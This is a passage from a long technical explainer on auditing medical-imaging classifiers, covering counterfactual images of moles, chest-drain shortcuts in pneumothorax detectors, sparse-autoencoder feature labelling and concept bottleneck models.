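For each photograph, the researchers used the generator to make a "benign" version of the mole, with a target score of 0.05, and a "malignant" version, with a target score of 0.95. In one example, Scanoma gave the original photograph a score of 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The benign version had a paler, more even mole and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. If the generator adds the same flaw to every image, comparing the two altered versions with each other, rather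 than with the original, prevents that flaw from being mistaken for a feature that the classifier uses.

The method is useful for an audit only if the generator doesn't change features that the classifier ignores. The loss indirectly discourages such changes, since they make the image less similar to the original without bringing the score closer to the target. In the published method, however, the discriminator compared altered images with real images that had received the target score. If high-scoring photographs often contained a ruler, adding one would lower the generator's loss even if the classifier ignored rulers. To avoid this, DeGrave and colleagues had the discriminator compare altered images with real images of every score.

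The researchers tested the new method of training the generator with a planted cue. A classifier was trained to recognise melanomas from images without red dots, so it was unlikely to rely on them. The researchers then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The generator trained by the published method altered the dot, which could have led an auditor to think that the classifier used it. The generator trained by the new method left the dot unchanged.

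The test is convincing when the altered feature is a small dot in a corner. Features that nearly always occur together in real skin may be harder to separate, because changing only one of them would make the image look unrealistic.

### What two dermatologists noticed

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible flaws. The team kept a photograph only if its altered versions for all five classifiers passed this check and scored on the correct sides of the classifiers' thresholds. That left 100 photographs from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, which gave 960 pairs of altered images. Twenty pairs took about half an hour to assess, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

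The pairs appeared in random order, and the dermatologists didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which image was the malignant version. They decided which image looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had assessed 100 pairs, the team turned their descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions.

The researchers counted a feature as pointing towards melanoma if the dermatologists noted it at least twice as often in the malignant versions as in the benign ones, and the reverse for features pointing towards a benign growth. The main results were:

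| Feature | Direction | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Melanoma for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the mole | Usually melanoma | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment lines | Melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differed between classifiers | Not in guidelines, but can indicate sun damage |
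| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes melanoma on clinical ones | No |
| More visible skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign for DeepDerm, melanoma for Scanoma | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Melanoma on clinical images, most often for SIIM-ISIC | No |

A darker mole was the most common difference for every classifier on both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers therefore relied at least partly on real evidence. They agreed much less about the surrounding skin, where the same change could raise one classifier's score and lower another's.

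Some of these background features may carry useful information. Skin grooves and hair can indicate where on the body a mole is, and brown spots can indicate past sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. But a feature may also be linked to melanoma in the training data only by chance. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, said in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to include many melanomas on hairy skin.

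The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifiers, except for ModelDerm, about which image in a pair looked more like a melanoma. On dermoscopic images, ModelDerm's agreement with the dermatologists was worse than chance. Scanoma agreed with them best, but other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier that responds to changes as a doctor would may still be worse at detecting melanoma.

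The altered images also helped explain individual errors. Scanoma gave a false alarm for a benign growth with an irregular pigment network and dark colouring. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. The mole's dark colour contributed to another of Scanoma's false alarms, but so did a lack of visible texture in the surrounding skin, which the researchers considered probably irrelevant. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it would have flagged if the mole had been paler and the surrounding skin redder and less hairy.

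### Recolouring 20,260 photographs

Each pair differed in several ways, so the dermatologists' notes alone can't establish the effect of any one feature. In 2019, other researchers isolated one feature by photographing patients' moles before and after marking the skin with surgical ink. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ink reduced a certified classifier's rate of correctly clearing benign growths from 84.1% to 45.8%.

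DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images towards a range of hues and compared each classifier's new scores with the old ones. A simple formula can change the colour of a whole photograph, but they knew of no reliable way to add or remove an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

The scores moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes had suggested. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. The largest average change for any classifier and hue was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. The shift in hue resembled a change in a camera's colour settings, so the same mole could get a noticeably different score under different lighting.

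In a fuller account, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports similar results from repeating the test with two other formulas for shifting colour. This is strong evidence that colour balance affects these classifiers. It doesn't directly confirm the findings about hair, skin grooves or brown spots, which the team couldn't edit in the same way.

The test also shows that how often the dermatologists noted a difference in a feature doesn't measure how strongly a classifier relies on it. They noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of SIIM-ISIC's dermoscopic pairs, more than for any other classifier, yet recolouring had its largest effect on DeepDerm. The frequency also depends on how often the feature occurs in the photographs, how easily the generator can change it and how easily a person notices it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction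 in which a feature differed but not on how often it differed.

### Skin tone or lighting

The most worrying result is that the classifiers consistently treated darker surrounding skin as a sign of melanoma. This was the second most common difference in clinical images. In some pairs only the edge of the mole or a shadow was darker, but in others all the skin was. The difference was most common for SIIM-ISIC, which had learned only from images of light skin.

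The classifiers may be giving higher scores to patients with darker skin, or they may be responding to dim lighting or camera settings. The generator can't separate these explanations, because a darker patient and a darker photograph may produce similar pixels. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with images of the eye, where generators of this type tend to mix patients' characteristics with camera type and lighting.

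DeGrave and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations by changing the brightness of the photographs with three formulas, but unlike in the colour test, their conclusions depended on the formula. Either explanation would be a concern. Many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin well, so even a classifier that responds only to lighting could work less well for patients with dark skin.

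The audit could also have missed some features. The dermatologists could report only what they could see and put into words. The generator resembles CycleGAN, which has difficulty changing large shapes, so it may rarely have changed the size of a mole even if size mattered to the classifier. Features rare in the photographs, such as stitches, were unlikely to appear. The results also don't show how features combine, for example whether hair matters only when the mole is pale.

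### Who can carry out such an audit

The researchers needed the classifier's weights to train a generator, because they had to calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's score. The developers of several other prominent systems refused to share their weights. ModelDerm's developers declined to release their latest version because they were commercialising it, so the team audited the 2018 version.

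The researchers extracted the two phone apps' networks from the Android installation files and rebuilt the networks in software that could calculate the slopes. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's. This approach works only if the app stores its network on the phone. If an app sends photographs to the developer's server, an outsider gets back only a score.

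They had to retrain the competition winner for a different reason. It combined 90 networks and ran each on eight versions of every image, so training a generator with it would have taken too much computation. Their smaller copy combined three networks and had an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original. The results for SIIM-ISIC therefore describe the smaller copy, not the winner.

Even with access to the weights, training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. An auditor would have to repeat this work for every new classifier, and probably for major updates.

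### Diffusion models and classifiers with a known answer

Newer audits often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained one on photographs of the retina, independently of any classifier. To alter a patient's photograph, they add noise and then remove it step by step. At each step, they use a classifier's gradients, which measure how its output changes with each pixel, to move the image towards the chosen diagnosis, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. Once the diffusion model is trained, altering an image takes about a minute.

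Specialists couldn't distinguish the altered photographs from real ones, though they could often recognise altered cross-sectional scans of the retina. An ordinary classifier's slopes tend to produce changes that people can barely see, so the team combined them with slopes from a second classifier trained to resist tiny, misleading changes. The altered images may therefore partly reflect what the second classifier uses, so their realism doesn't guarantee an accurate audit.

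Rahman and colleagues tested whether a diffusion-based audit gives correct results. Their diffusion model has seven controls, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. An auditor moves one control from 0 to 1 and records how the classifier's score changes. The audit requires only the scores, so it could also work for a classifier whose developer withholds the weights.

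To check the audit, the researchers trained classifiers to detect a single sign, such as irregular pigmentation, and tested whether the audit identified that sign. The first attempt failed by the rule they had set beforehand. They had trained one classifier to distinguish images rated highest for a blue-white veil, a whitish haze over blue pigment, from those rated lowest. Almost no images had a clear veil, and the two groups differed much more in their blood vessels and pigment lines than in the veil. The classifier responded more strongly to the vessel control than to the veil control, so the audit may well have correctly identified what the classifier had learned.

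The researchers then paired images that differed in one sign but were similar in the other six. The audit identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers trained on such pairs, while their version of TCAV identified it for 11. The same model had supplied the ratings for these pairs and for training the diffusion model, so its errors could have affected both. With ratings from a second model, the audit was right for all 12 classifiers, but these covered only three of the four signs because the fourth had too few pairs. Both rating models were trained on the same images, so they weren't fully independent.

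The team also audited real melanoma classifiers. They turned up the pigmentation control and measured the change in the raw score, which is the score before it is converted to a probability (*s* in the ward example). The table gives the average change, and the last column is calculated from it.

| Training data | Classifiers that responded | Average change in score | Odds of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
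| ISIC 2020 | 15 of 15 | +3.12 | Multiplied by about 23 |
| HAM10000 | 6 of 6 | +4.01 | Multiplied by about 55 |

A change of 3.12 would raise an estimated risk of 10% to about 72%. The result supports DeGrave and colleagues' finding that melanoma classifiers rely on pigmentation. However, the pigmentation control also changed other features, and it increased the veil more than it increased pigmentation on the second model's scale. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the effect to the veil, but left much of the variation in the scores unexplained.

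Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, which kept the classifiers from learning what distinguishes melanoma. Eleven of them still responded more to pigmentation than to the other three signs. Relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores, the response of the first six classifiers trained on real diagnoses was about four times the average for the shuffled ones. A dark mole may produce a strong response in almost any image network, so an auditor needs this comparison to judge whether a response is related to melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues reported no such comparison for their five classifiers.

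The diffusion model made images of only 128 by 128 pixels, and real classifiers were poor at telling its melanomas from its benign growths, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68. The seven controls also limit what the audit can discover. They cover neither hair nor skin grooves, which DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists could report without anyone having suspected them beforehand.

Editing a suspected feature is still useful when the auditor knows what to test. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs. In their training data, the direction of the X-ray beam was linked to the diagnosis at ten different strengths. As the link became stronger, the classifiers' AUC fell gradually on ordinary images but dropped towards chance on copies edited to show the other beam direction.

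## A collapsed-lung detector that learned to see the chest drain

DeGrave and colleagues needed two dermatologists to describe how their altered photographs of moles differed. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues gave a similar task to a language model, which labelled features inside a network that reads chest X-rays. They used the labels to make a classifier rely less on a shortcut. Radiologists already knew about it, so the researchers could check whether the language model had found it.

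The classifier detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray the drain is a clear line, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint. If most pneumothorax patients in the training data have already been treated, a network can lower its loss by detecting the drain. But doctors already know about the patients with drains, and they need a classifier that finds untreated patients, whom a drain detector misses.

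### Scores with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found signs of this shortcut in a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays. John Zech, who led the pneumonia study, had built the network to reproduce a well-known earlier system. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then recorded whether each pneumothorax X-ray in the test set showed one:

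| Pneumothorax X-rays | Share of cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, about the same as the original system's, so the usual evaluation gave no hint of a problem. (If all three AUCs used the same negative X-rays, the overall figure would be 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed.)

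The team also tried to find the subgroup automatically, by grouping pneumothorax X-rays that produced similar activations in the network. In a group with few errors, 84% of the X-rays showed a drain, compared with 17% in a group with many errors. Someone comparing the two groups might have noticed the drains even without suspecting them beforehand. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

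A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the network relies on the drain, because patients with drains may also have larger pneumothoraces. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds better evidence. In two collections of X-rays, networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to patients with drains, including those who had no pneumothorax. Pneumothorax size can't explain the higher scores in patients without one, although they may have had other visible lung problems.

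The gap also appears in CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays from Stanford. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

Researchers can make the shortcut much stronger through their choice of training data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* reports a CheXpert experiment in which three-quarters of the training patients with pneumothorax had a drain and three-quarters of the others had none. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images had an AUC of 0.995 on test patients who fit this pattern and 0.23 on those who didn't. An AUC of 0.23 means that a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax got a higher score than a pneumothorax patient without a drain 77% of the time.

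The researchers then adjusted the network's scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. The AUC became 0.73 both for patients who fit the pattern and for those who broke it. They hadn't changed the network's weights, so its original scores must already have contained evidence of the disease. But the adjustment works only if someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

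### How a sparse autoencoder works

An auditor could look for such a shortcut by examining a network's activations one at a time, but a single activation may respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites a famous example, a unit in a photograph classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been that networks represent more features than they have units, so each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mix of many activations.

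A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activations as a longer list of feature values, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. The basic version, which Witte and colleagues used on pathology images, has two steps:

*h* = ReLU(*E*(*z* − *c*) + *b*)

*ẑ* = *Dh* + *c*

Here *z* is the list of activations, *h* is the list of feature values, and *ẑ* is the rebuilt version of *z*. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The autoencoder learns the numbers in *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*, and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training minimises this loss:

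‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² + *λ* × (the sum of the values in *h*)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few of them. A larger *λ* leads to fewer active features but usually larger errors.

In an invented example, a network has only two activations for each patch of an X-ray, and the autoencoder has three features. Their directions are (1, 0) for a drain, (−0.6, 0.8) for the edge of a collapsed lung and (−0.6, −0.8) for an electrode. For simplicity, *b* and *c* are zero and *E* uses the same directions as *D*. If the activations are (−3, 4), the value for the lung edge is (−0.6 × −3) + (0.8 × 4) = 5. The drain's value is −3 and the electrode's is −1.4, so ReLU sets both to zero.

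| Patch shows | Activations | Drain | Lung edge | Electrode | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (5, 0) |
| Lung edge | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (−3, 4) |
| Electrode | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (−3, −4) |
| Drain and lung edge | (2, 4) | 2 | 2 | 0 | (0.8, 1.6) |

The autoencoder rebuilds the first three patches exactly, even though there are more features than activations. For the last patch it picks the right two features, but the rebuilt activations are only 40% as large as the originals.

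Someone still has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. A dictionary may have thousands of features, so researchers increasingly leave the naming to a language model.

### A language model looks for suspicious features

Fel and colleagues took 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert, each from a different patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither. The drain therefore predicted the pneumothorax label perfectly, as the metal marker did in the ward example. Software had detected the drains, so some of those labels may be wrong.

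The researchers passed the images through RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, and kept its weights fixed. RAD-DINO produces 768 numbers for each patch of an image. The researchers averaged these over all the patches and trained a simple classifier with one weight for each of the 768 averages. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output for individual patches. This version keeps the 64 largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising active features.

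The team selected the 120 features that best separated the training images with pneumothorax from those without it. In these data, such a feature could mark the disease, the drain or anything else that tends to accompany either one. For each feature, the team gave the language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five training X-rays that activated the feature most strongly, with the active patches highlighted. The model wrote a short description of the feature and rated it on scales from 0 to 10.

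The researchers tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the language model that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain and asked how clearly each feature marked a tube or line. The model scored 24 features at 8 or higher. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked whether each feature marked something that wasn't evidence of pneumothorax but might be correlated with the label. This time 38 features scored at least 8, including 18 of the first 24.

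With the general instructions, the language model also picked out electrodes near the shoulders, black strips at the edge of the image and text printed at the top. Some of the text indicated whether the X-ray came from a portable scanner. These features could be real shortcuts too.

The general instructions are closer to a real audit, in which nobody knows the shortcut beforehand, but they listed medical devices, image borders and printed text as typical suspicious cues. The language model had probably also learned from medical writing that doctors treat pneumothorax with drains. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts that no one has described, such as faint differences between scanners.

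### Making reliance costly

The next task was to turn the suspicious features into directions among RAD-DINO's 768 numbers, which the classifier could then learn to ignore. The team used 600 further X-rays, with 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and followed these steps:

1. Score each X-ray by how strongly it activates the suspicious features.
2. Among patients with pneumothorax, pair the highest-scoring X-rays with the lowest-scoring ones, and do the same among patients without it. This gives 240 pairs.
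3. Subtract the numbers for the low-scoring X-ray in each pair from those for the high-scoring one, and average the differences. The result is the main direction, *v*.
4. Add further directions that capture how the differences vary from pair to pair.

Both X-rays in a pair have the same diagnosis, so *v* should contain little information about the disease. If *v* mixed the drain with the disease, as TCAV's direction can, a classifier trained to ignore *v* would also ignore real evidence of pneumothorax.

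They then trained the classifier with an extra penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (reliance on *v*)²

The simplest measure of reliance for this classifier is how much its score changes when the representation moves one unit along *v*. If *w* is the list of the classifier's weights, the change is the dot product *w*·*v*, which is calculated by multiplying each weight by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results.

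In the ward example, the networks with weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) for opacity and the marker all had a training loss of 0.018. If *v* points along the marker, reliance on *v* is the marker's weight. With *λ* set to 0.01, the penalty adds 0, 0.04 and 0.16 to the three losses, so the network that uses only opacity now has the lowest loss. Its classifier gives the marker no weight, although the representation still encodes it.

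Another version multiplies *w*·*v* by the amount of *v* in the image, so an X-ray counts for more if the suspicious features are prominent in it.

The team could also have taken the direction from a probe, but this had worked less well in their experiment with bird photographs. In that experiment, the background matched the type of bird in every training image, and they wanted the classifier to ignore it. Its worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalised direction came from the difference between averages and about 80% when it came from a probe. A probe learns whichever direction best separates the two groups, which can differ from the direction in which the representation moves when the background changes.

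Penalising a feature can change how a network encodes it, so an auditor has to repeat the audit after the repair.

### Fourteen patients out of 25

The researchers tested the classifiers on 100 patients, 25 in each of four groups (with or without pneumothorax, and with or without a drain). After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%. It was 56.0% when they trained the same kind of classifier on data in which drains were equally common among patients with and without pneumothorax.

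When the researchers calculated the direction from drain labels, every type of penalty closed most of this gap. With the features the language model chose, several repaired classifiers reached 56.0% or slightly more. Reaching that level required penalising more than one direction, and eight worked better than one. Drains differ in side, course and position, which may be why a single direction isn't enough. The language model may also have found other shortcuts.

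The language model had clearly found the drain. With both sets of instructions, the directions calculated from its choices contained about 98% of the length of the direction calculated from drain labels.

The accuracy figures are much less certain, because each patient in a group of 25 changes the accuracy by four percentage points. An accuracy of 56% means 14 correct answers, with a standard error of about 10 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 37% to 73%. The team averaged the results over three training runs, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few test patients. If a repaired classifier beats balanced training by a few points, the difference may come from one or two patients. The rise from 33.3% to 56%, about six patients, is more believable because several versions of the penalty produced a similar gain, though all were tested on the same 100 patients.

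Even 56% is a poor result for a yes-or-no question. Tossing a coin would give 50% accuracy in each group on average, and about 40% in whichever of the four groups came out worst. The classifier trained on balanced data, where drains didn't help predict a collapsed lung, did no better than the repaired ones, so the drain wasn't the only problem. The small training set and wrong labels may have contributed, as may averaging RAD-DINO's output over the whole image, which could dilute the signs of a small pneumothorax.

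The repair also depended on drain labels, even though the language model never received any. The researchers used the labels to balance the 600 X-rays from which they calculated the directions. They also chose the penalty strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, again 25 for each combination. A hospital that didn't suspect drains couldn't have assembled either set. The experiment supports using a language model to suggest shortcuts, but a hospital would still need to collect labelled cases before repairing the classifier this way.

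### Deleting the features of a scanner

Witte and colleagues made a more direct repair by setting suspicious features to zero. They wanted to predict from images of prostate tissue whether a patient's cancer would return within five years of surgery. Their autoencoder converted the 768 numbers from a pathology foundation model into 3,840 features. They used no language model because they knew which scanner had produced each image.

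They had images of the same tissue from two scanners and trained a simple classifier to tell these apart from the features. They then deleted the features that pointed most strongly to the second scanner and trained a new classifier to predict relapse, using images from the first scanner only. The table shows its AUC on both scanners and on four sets of images with unfamiliar tissue preparation or scanning:

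| Input to the relapse classifier | Two familiar scanners | Four unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original 768 numbers | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features deleted | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features deleted | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Most of the small gain on the familiar scanners came from switching to sparse features, before the team deleted any. On the unfamiliar images, the classifier did better than the original only after the team deleted nine-tenths of the features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scanner influences only a few features. A classifier with 340 inputs may also generalise better just because it is simpler.

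The average also masks a failure on one of the four unfamiliar sets, where deleting 3,500 features lowered the AUC from 0.605 to 0.586. Whatever changed in those images may not be among the differences between two scanners.

### What the features leave out

An audit based on sparse features can miss a shortcut if the autoencoder fails to capture it, or captures it in a feature that nobody examines or understands.

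*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) measured how much autoencoders capture of the numbers that two foundation models produce for 909,873 CT and MRI images. The models were BiomedParse, trained on medical images, and DINOv3, trained on general ones. The best autoencoders reproduced 94.1% of the variation in BiomedParse's numbers and 84.1% of the variation in DINOv3's. The 5.9% missing for BiomedParse could still contain a shortcut, because a shortcut can lie along a single direction. BiomedParse produces 1,536 numbers per image, and if the variation were spread evenly over them, 5.9% would equal the variation in about 90 of them.

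They also tested how well simple classifiers could recognise anatomy from the sparse features. With only ten features, the classifiers kept 87.8% of the AUC they had with BiomedParse's original numbers (0.907) and 82.4% of the AUC they had with DINOv3's (0.912). These percentages overstate how much was kept, because an AUC of 0.5 is chance, so random guessing would score about 55% of either original AUC. Counting only performance above chance, ten features kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3. Even with a full set of features, the best results on this measure were about 78% and 85%.

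In Fel and colleagues' experiment, the classifier used RAD-DINO's original numbers, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. The penalty covered at most a few of the 768 possible directions, so the classifier could still use any shortcut in the others.

Naming the features is harder than computing them. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to label nearly every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 from MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. For each feature, the language model GPT-4o read 50 examples, some of which activated the feature strongly, and wrote a description. The researchers then tested whether a language model could predict from the description alone which of 200 other examples would activate the feature.

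Only 288 descriptions, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75 in this test. Another 7,500, or 46%, scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. One of the best, with a score of 0.96, described chest tubes that doctors had inserted or removed, so the drain is probably an unusually easy feature to name. Many of the unsuccessful descriptions were generic, such as a comparison of current and earlier images.

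The low share may partly reflect how the team produced the labels. GPT-4o received only the text that accompanied each X-ray, because the researchers doubted that it could read medical images reliably. It would therefore find it nearly impossible to describe a feature that responds to something in the picture that the report doesn't mention.

A good description of a feature also doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. Bouzid and colleagues tested this effect by adding a feature's direction to MAIRA-2's activations while the model wrote a report. If the description is right, the report should change to match it and in no other way. This happened for some features, but for others unrelated content changed too, or nothing changed.

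| Study | Features in the dictionary | Features a language model described |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | 12,288 | 120 (1.0%) |
| Wesp and colleagues | 8,192 for each network | 100 for each network (1.2%) |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 16,384 | 16,299 (99.5%), of which 288 scored above 0.75 |

Wesp and colleagues had much better results with their descriptions, but they chose the 100 features from each model that most consistently marked the same organs. For each feature, a second run of the same language model looked at a set of images and had to pick the matching description out of five. It picked correctly for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance. The images showed only normal anatomy and no clinician checked the descriptions, so the test didn't measure how well the method describes signs of disease or treatment.

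### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Plausible descriptions can be misleading even when a language model agrees with them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found what looked like a brain response to the pictures. The paper warns that sparse autoencoders, like heat maps and probes, can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random.

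Wesp and colleagues included a random network for comparison. An autoencoder could reproduce up to 91.5% of the variation in its numbers, almost as much as for the trained BiomedParse, but classifiers that used its features had AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.65. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features mean anything. The best scores for how consistently features marked the same organs were 0.71 for DINOv3, 0.39 for BiomedParse and 0.20 for the random network. The trained networks had higher best scores, but some of BiomedParse's autoencoders scored no higher than those for the random network.

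Researchers who study much larger networks have become less confident that they can explain them fully. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to do so by breaking networks into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Both teams work mainly on language models, but medical auditors use the same kind of tool and also struggle to know what their list of features leaves out.

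Cammarata disagrees that networks need a second network to untangle them. He argues that units such as the one for cats and cars resulted mostly from flawed designs and weak inspection methods. In an improved version of that classifier, he found that at least 99% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and his evidence comes from general image and language models rather than medical ones. If he is right, an auditor could inspect a network's own units without losing the part that an autoencoder fails to reproduce.

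## Eye scans and knee X-rays: systems with a readable middle stage

Auditors who use a sparse autoencoder have thousands of features to name after a network has learned them. Developers can avoid this task by deciding in advance what the middle stage of the system must output and training it on examples of that output. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for eye scans, built by the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

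### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. It recommends one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

One network turns the scan into a tissue map, which assigns every point to one of 15 classes, including normal tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. A second network receives only the map and uses it to choose the referral and estimate the probabilities of ten diagnoses.

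The first network learned from 877 scans. Eye doctors marked the tissue by hand in only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which took as much work as marking 21 scans completely. The second network learned from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, each labelled with the right referral. The first network produced the tissue maps for these scans, so nobody marked them by hand.

On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they saw only the same scans. The team also trained a network to go directly from scan to referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%. On this scanner, the system was as accurate with the readable stage as without it.

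### A failure on a second scanner

Both networks had learned only from scans made by Topcon machines. The team then tested the system on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg machine, whose images have higher contrast, and nearly half of the referrals were wrong. The tissue maps showed that this happened because the first network had labeled the unfamiliar appearance as extra layers of the retina. The system's five copies of this network also produced very different maps of the same eye.

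The team marked slices from 152 Heidelberg scans, made small changes to the first network's design, and retrained it on scans from both machines. They left the second network unchanged.

| Test scanner | Marked scans for the first network | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 877 Topcon | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| Heidelberg | 877 Topcon | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
| Heidelberg | 877 Topcon, 152 Heidelberg | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |

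The patients and the second network were the same before and after the repair, so nearly all the extra errors must have come from bad maps. An end-to-end network produces no map, so if one had failed in this way, the team would have known only that its referrals were wrong. They could not have told whether the new images had confused it or the new patients had different diseases. To retrain it, they would probably have needed Heidelberg scans labelled with the right referral, which the two-stage system did not require.

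The experiment doesn't show that a two-stage system is more robust. De Fauw and colleagues tested their end-to-end network only on Topcon scans, so its performance on scans from other makes is unknown. The first network in the two-stage system also learns from raw pixels, and it failed badly on the new scanner. The 116 patients may have been fairly easy to assess, since five specialists who also had the clinical notes made only two to four errors each. On a third make of scanner, retraining with six marked scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%, but that test had only 61 scans.

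### Ten concepts for a knee

A concept bottleneck uses a short list of human-named properties in place of a tissue map with millions of points. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one with 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection from which other networks learned to predict who avoids refried beans. Their model graded arthritis from 0 to 3.

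They took an ordinary image network and shrank one layer to ten units. Each unit had to predict one sign that radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the space in the joint. A small second network calculated the grade from these ten numbers alone. The team compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** The first part learns to predict the concepts from X-rays, and the second learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' concept values.
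- **Sequential:** The first part learns in the same way, but the second learns from the first part's predictions, including its mistakes. De Fauw and colleagues trained their system like this.
- **Joint:** Both parts learn together, with a loss equal to the error in the grade plus *λ* times the error in the concepts. If *λ* is close to zero, this is almost end-to-end learning.

The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.435 of a grade with independent training and 0.418 with the other two methods. An end-to-end network had an error of 0.441, so the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy. The sequential model matched the end-to-end network with about a quarter of the training data. Labels for an intermediate step can make a task easier to learn, an effect that was more extreme in the parity experiments.

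The bottleneck also gave some protection against shortcuts in a test with bird photographs. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. A concept such as wing colour applies to many species, so during training it appeared against many backgrounds and no single background predicted it well.

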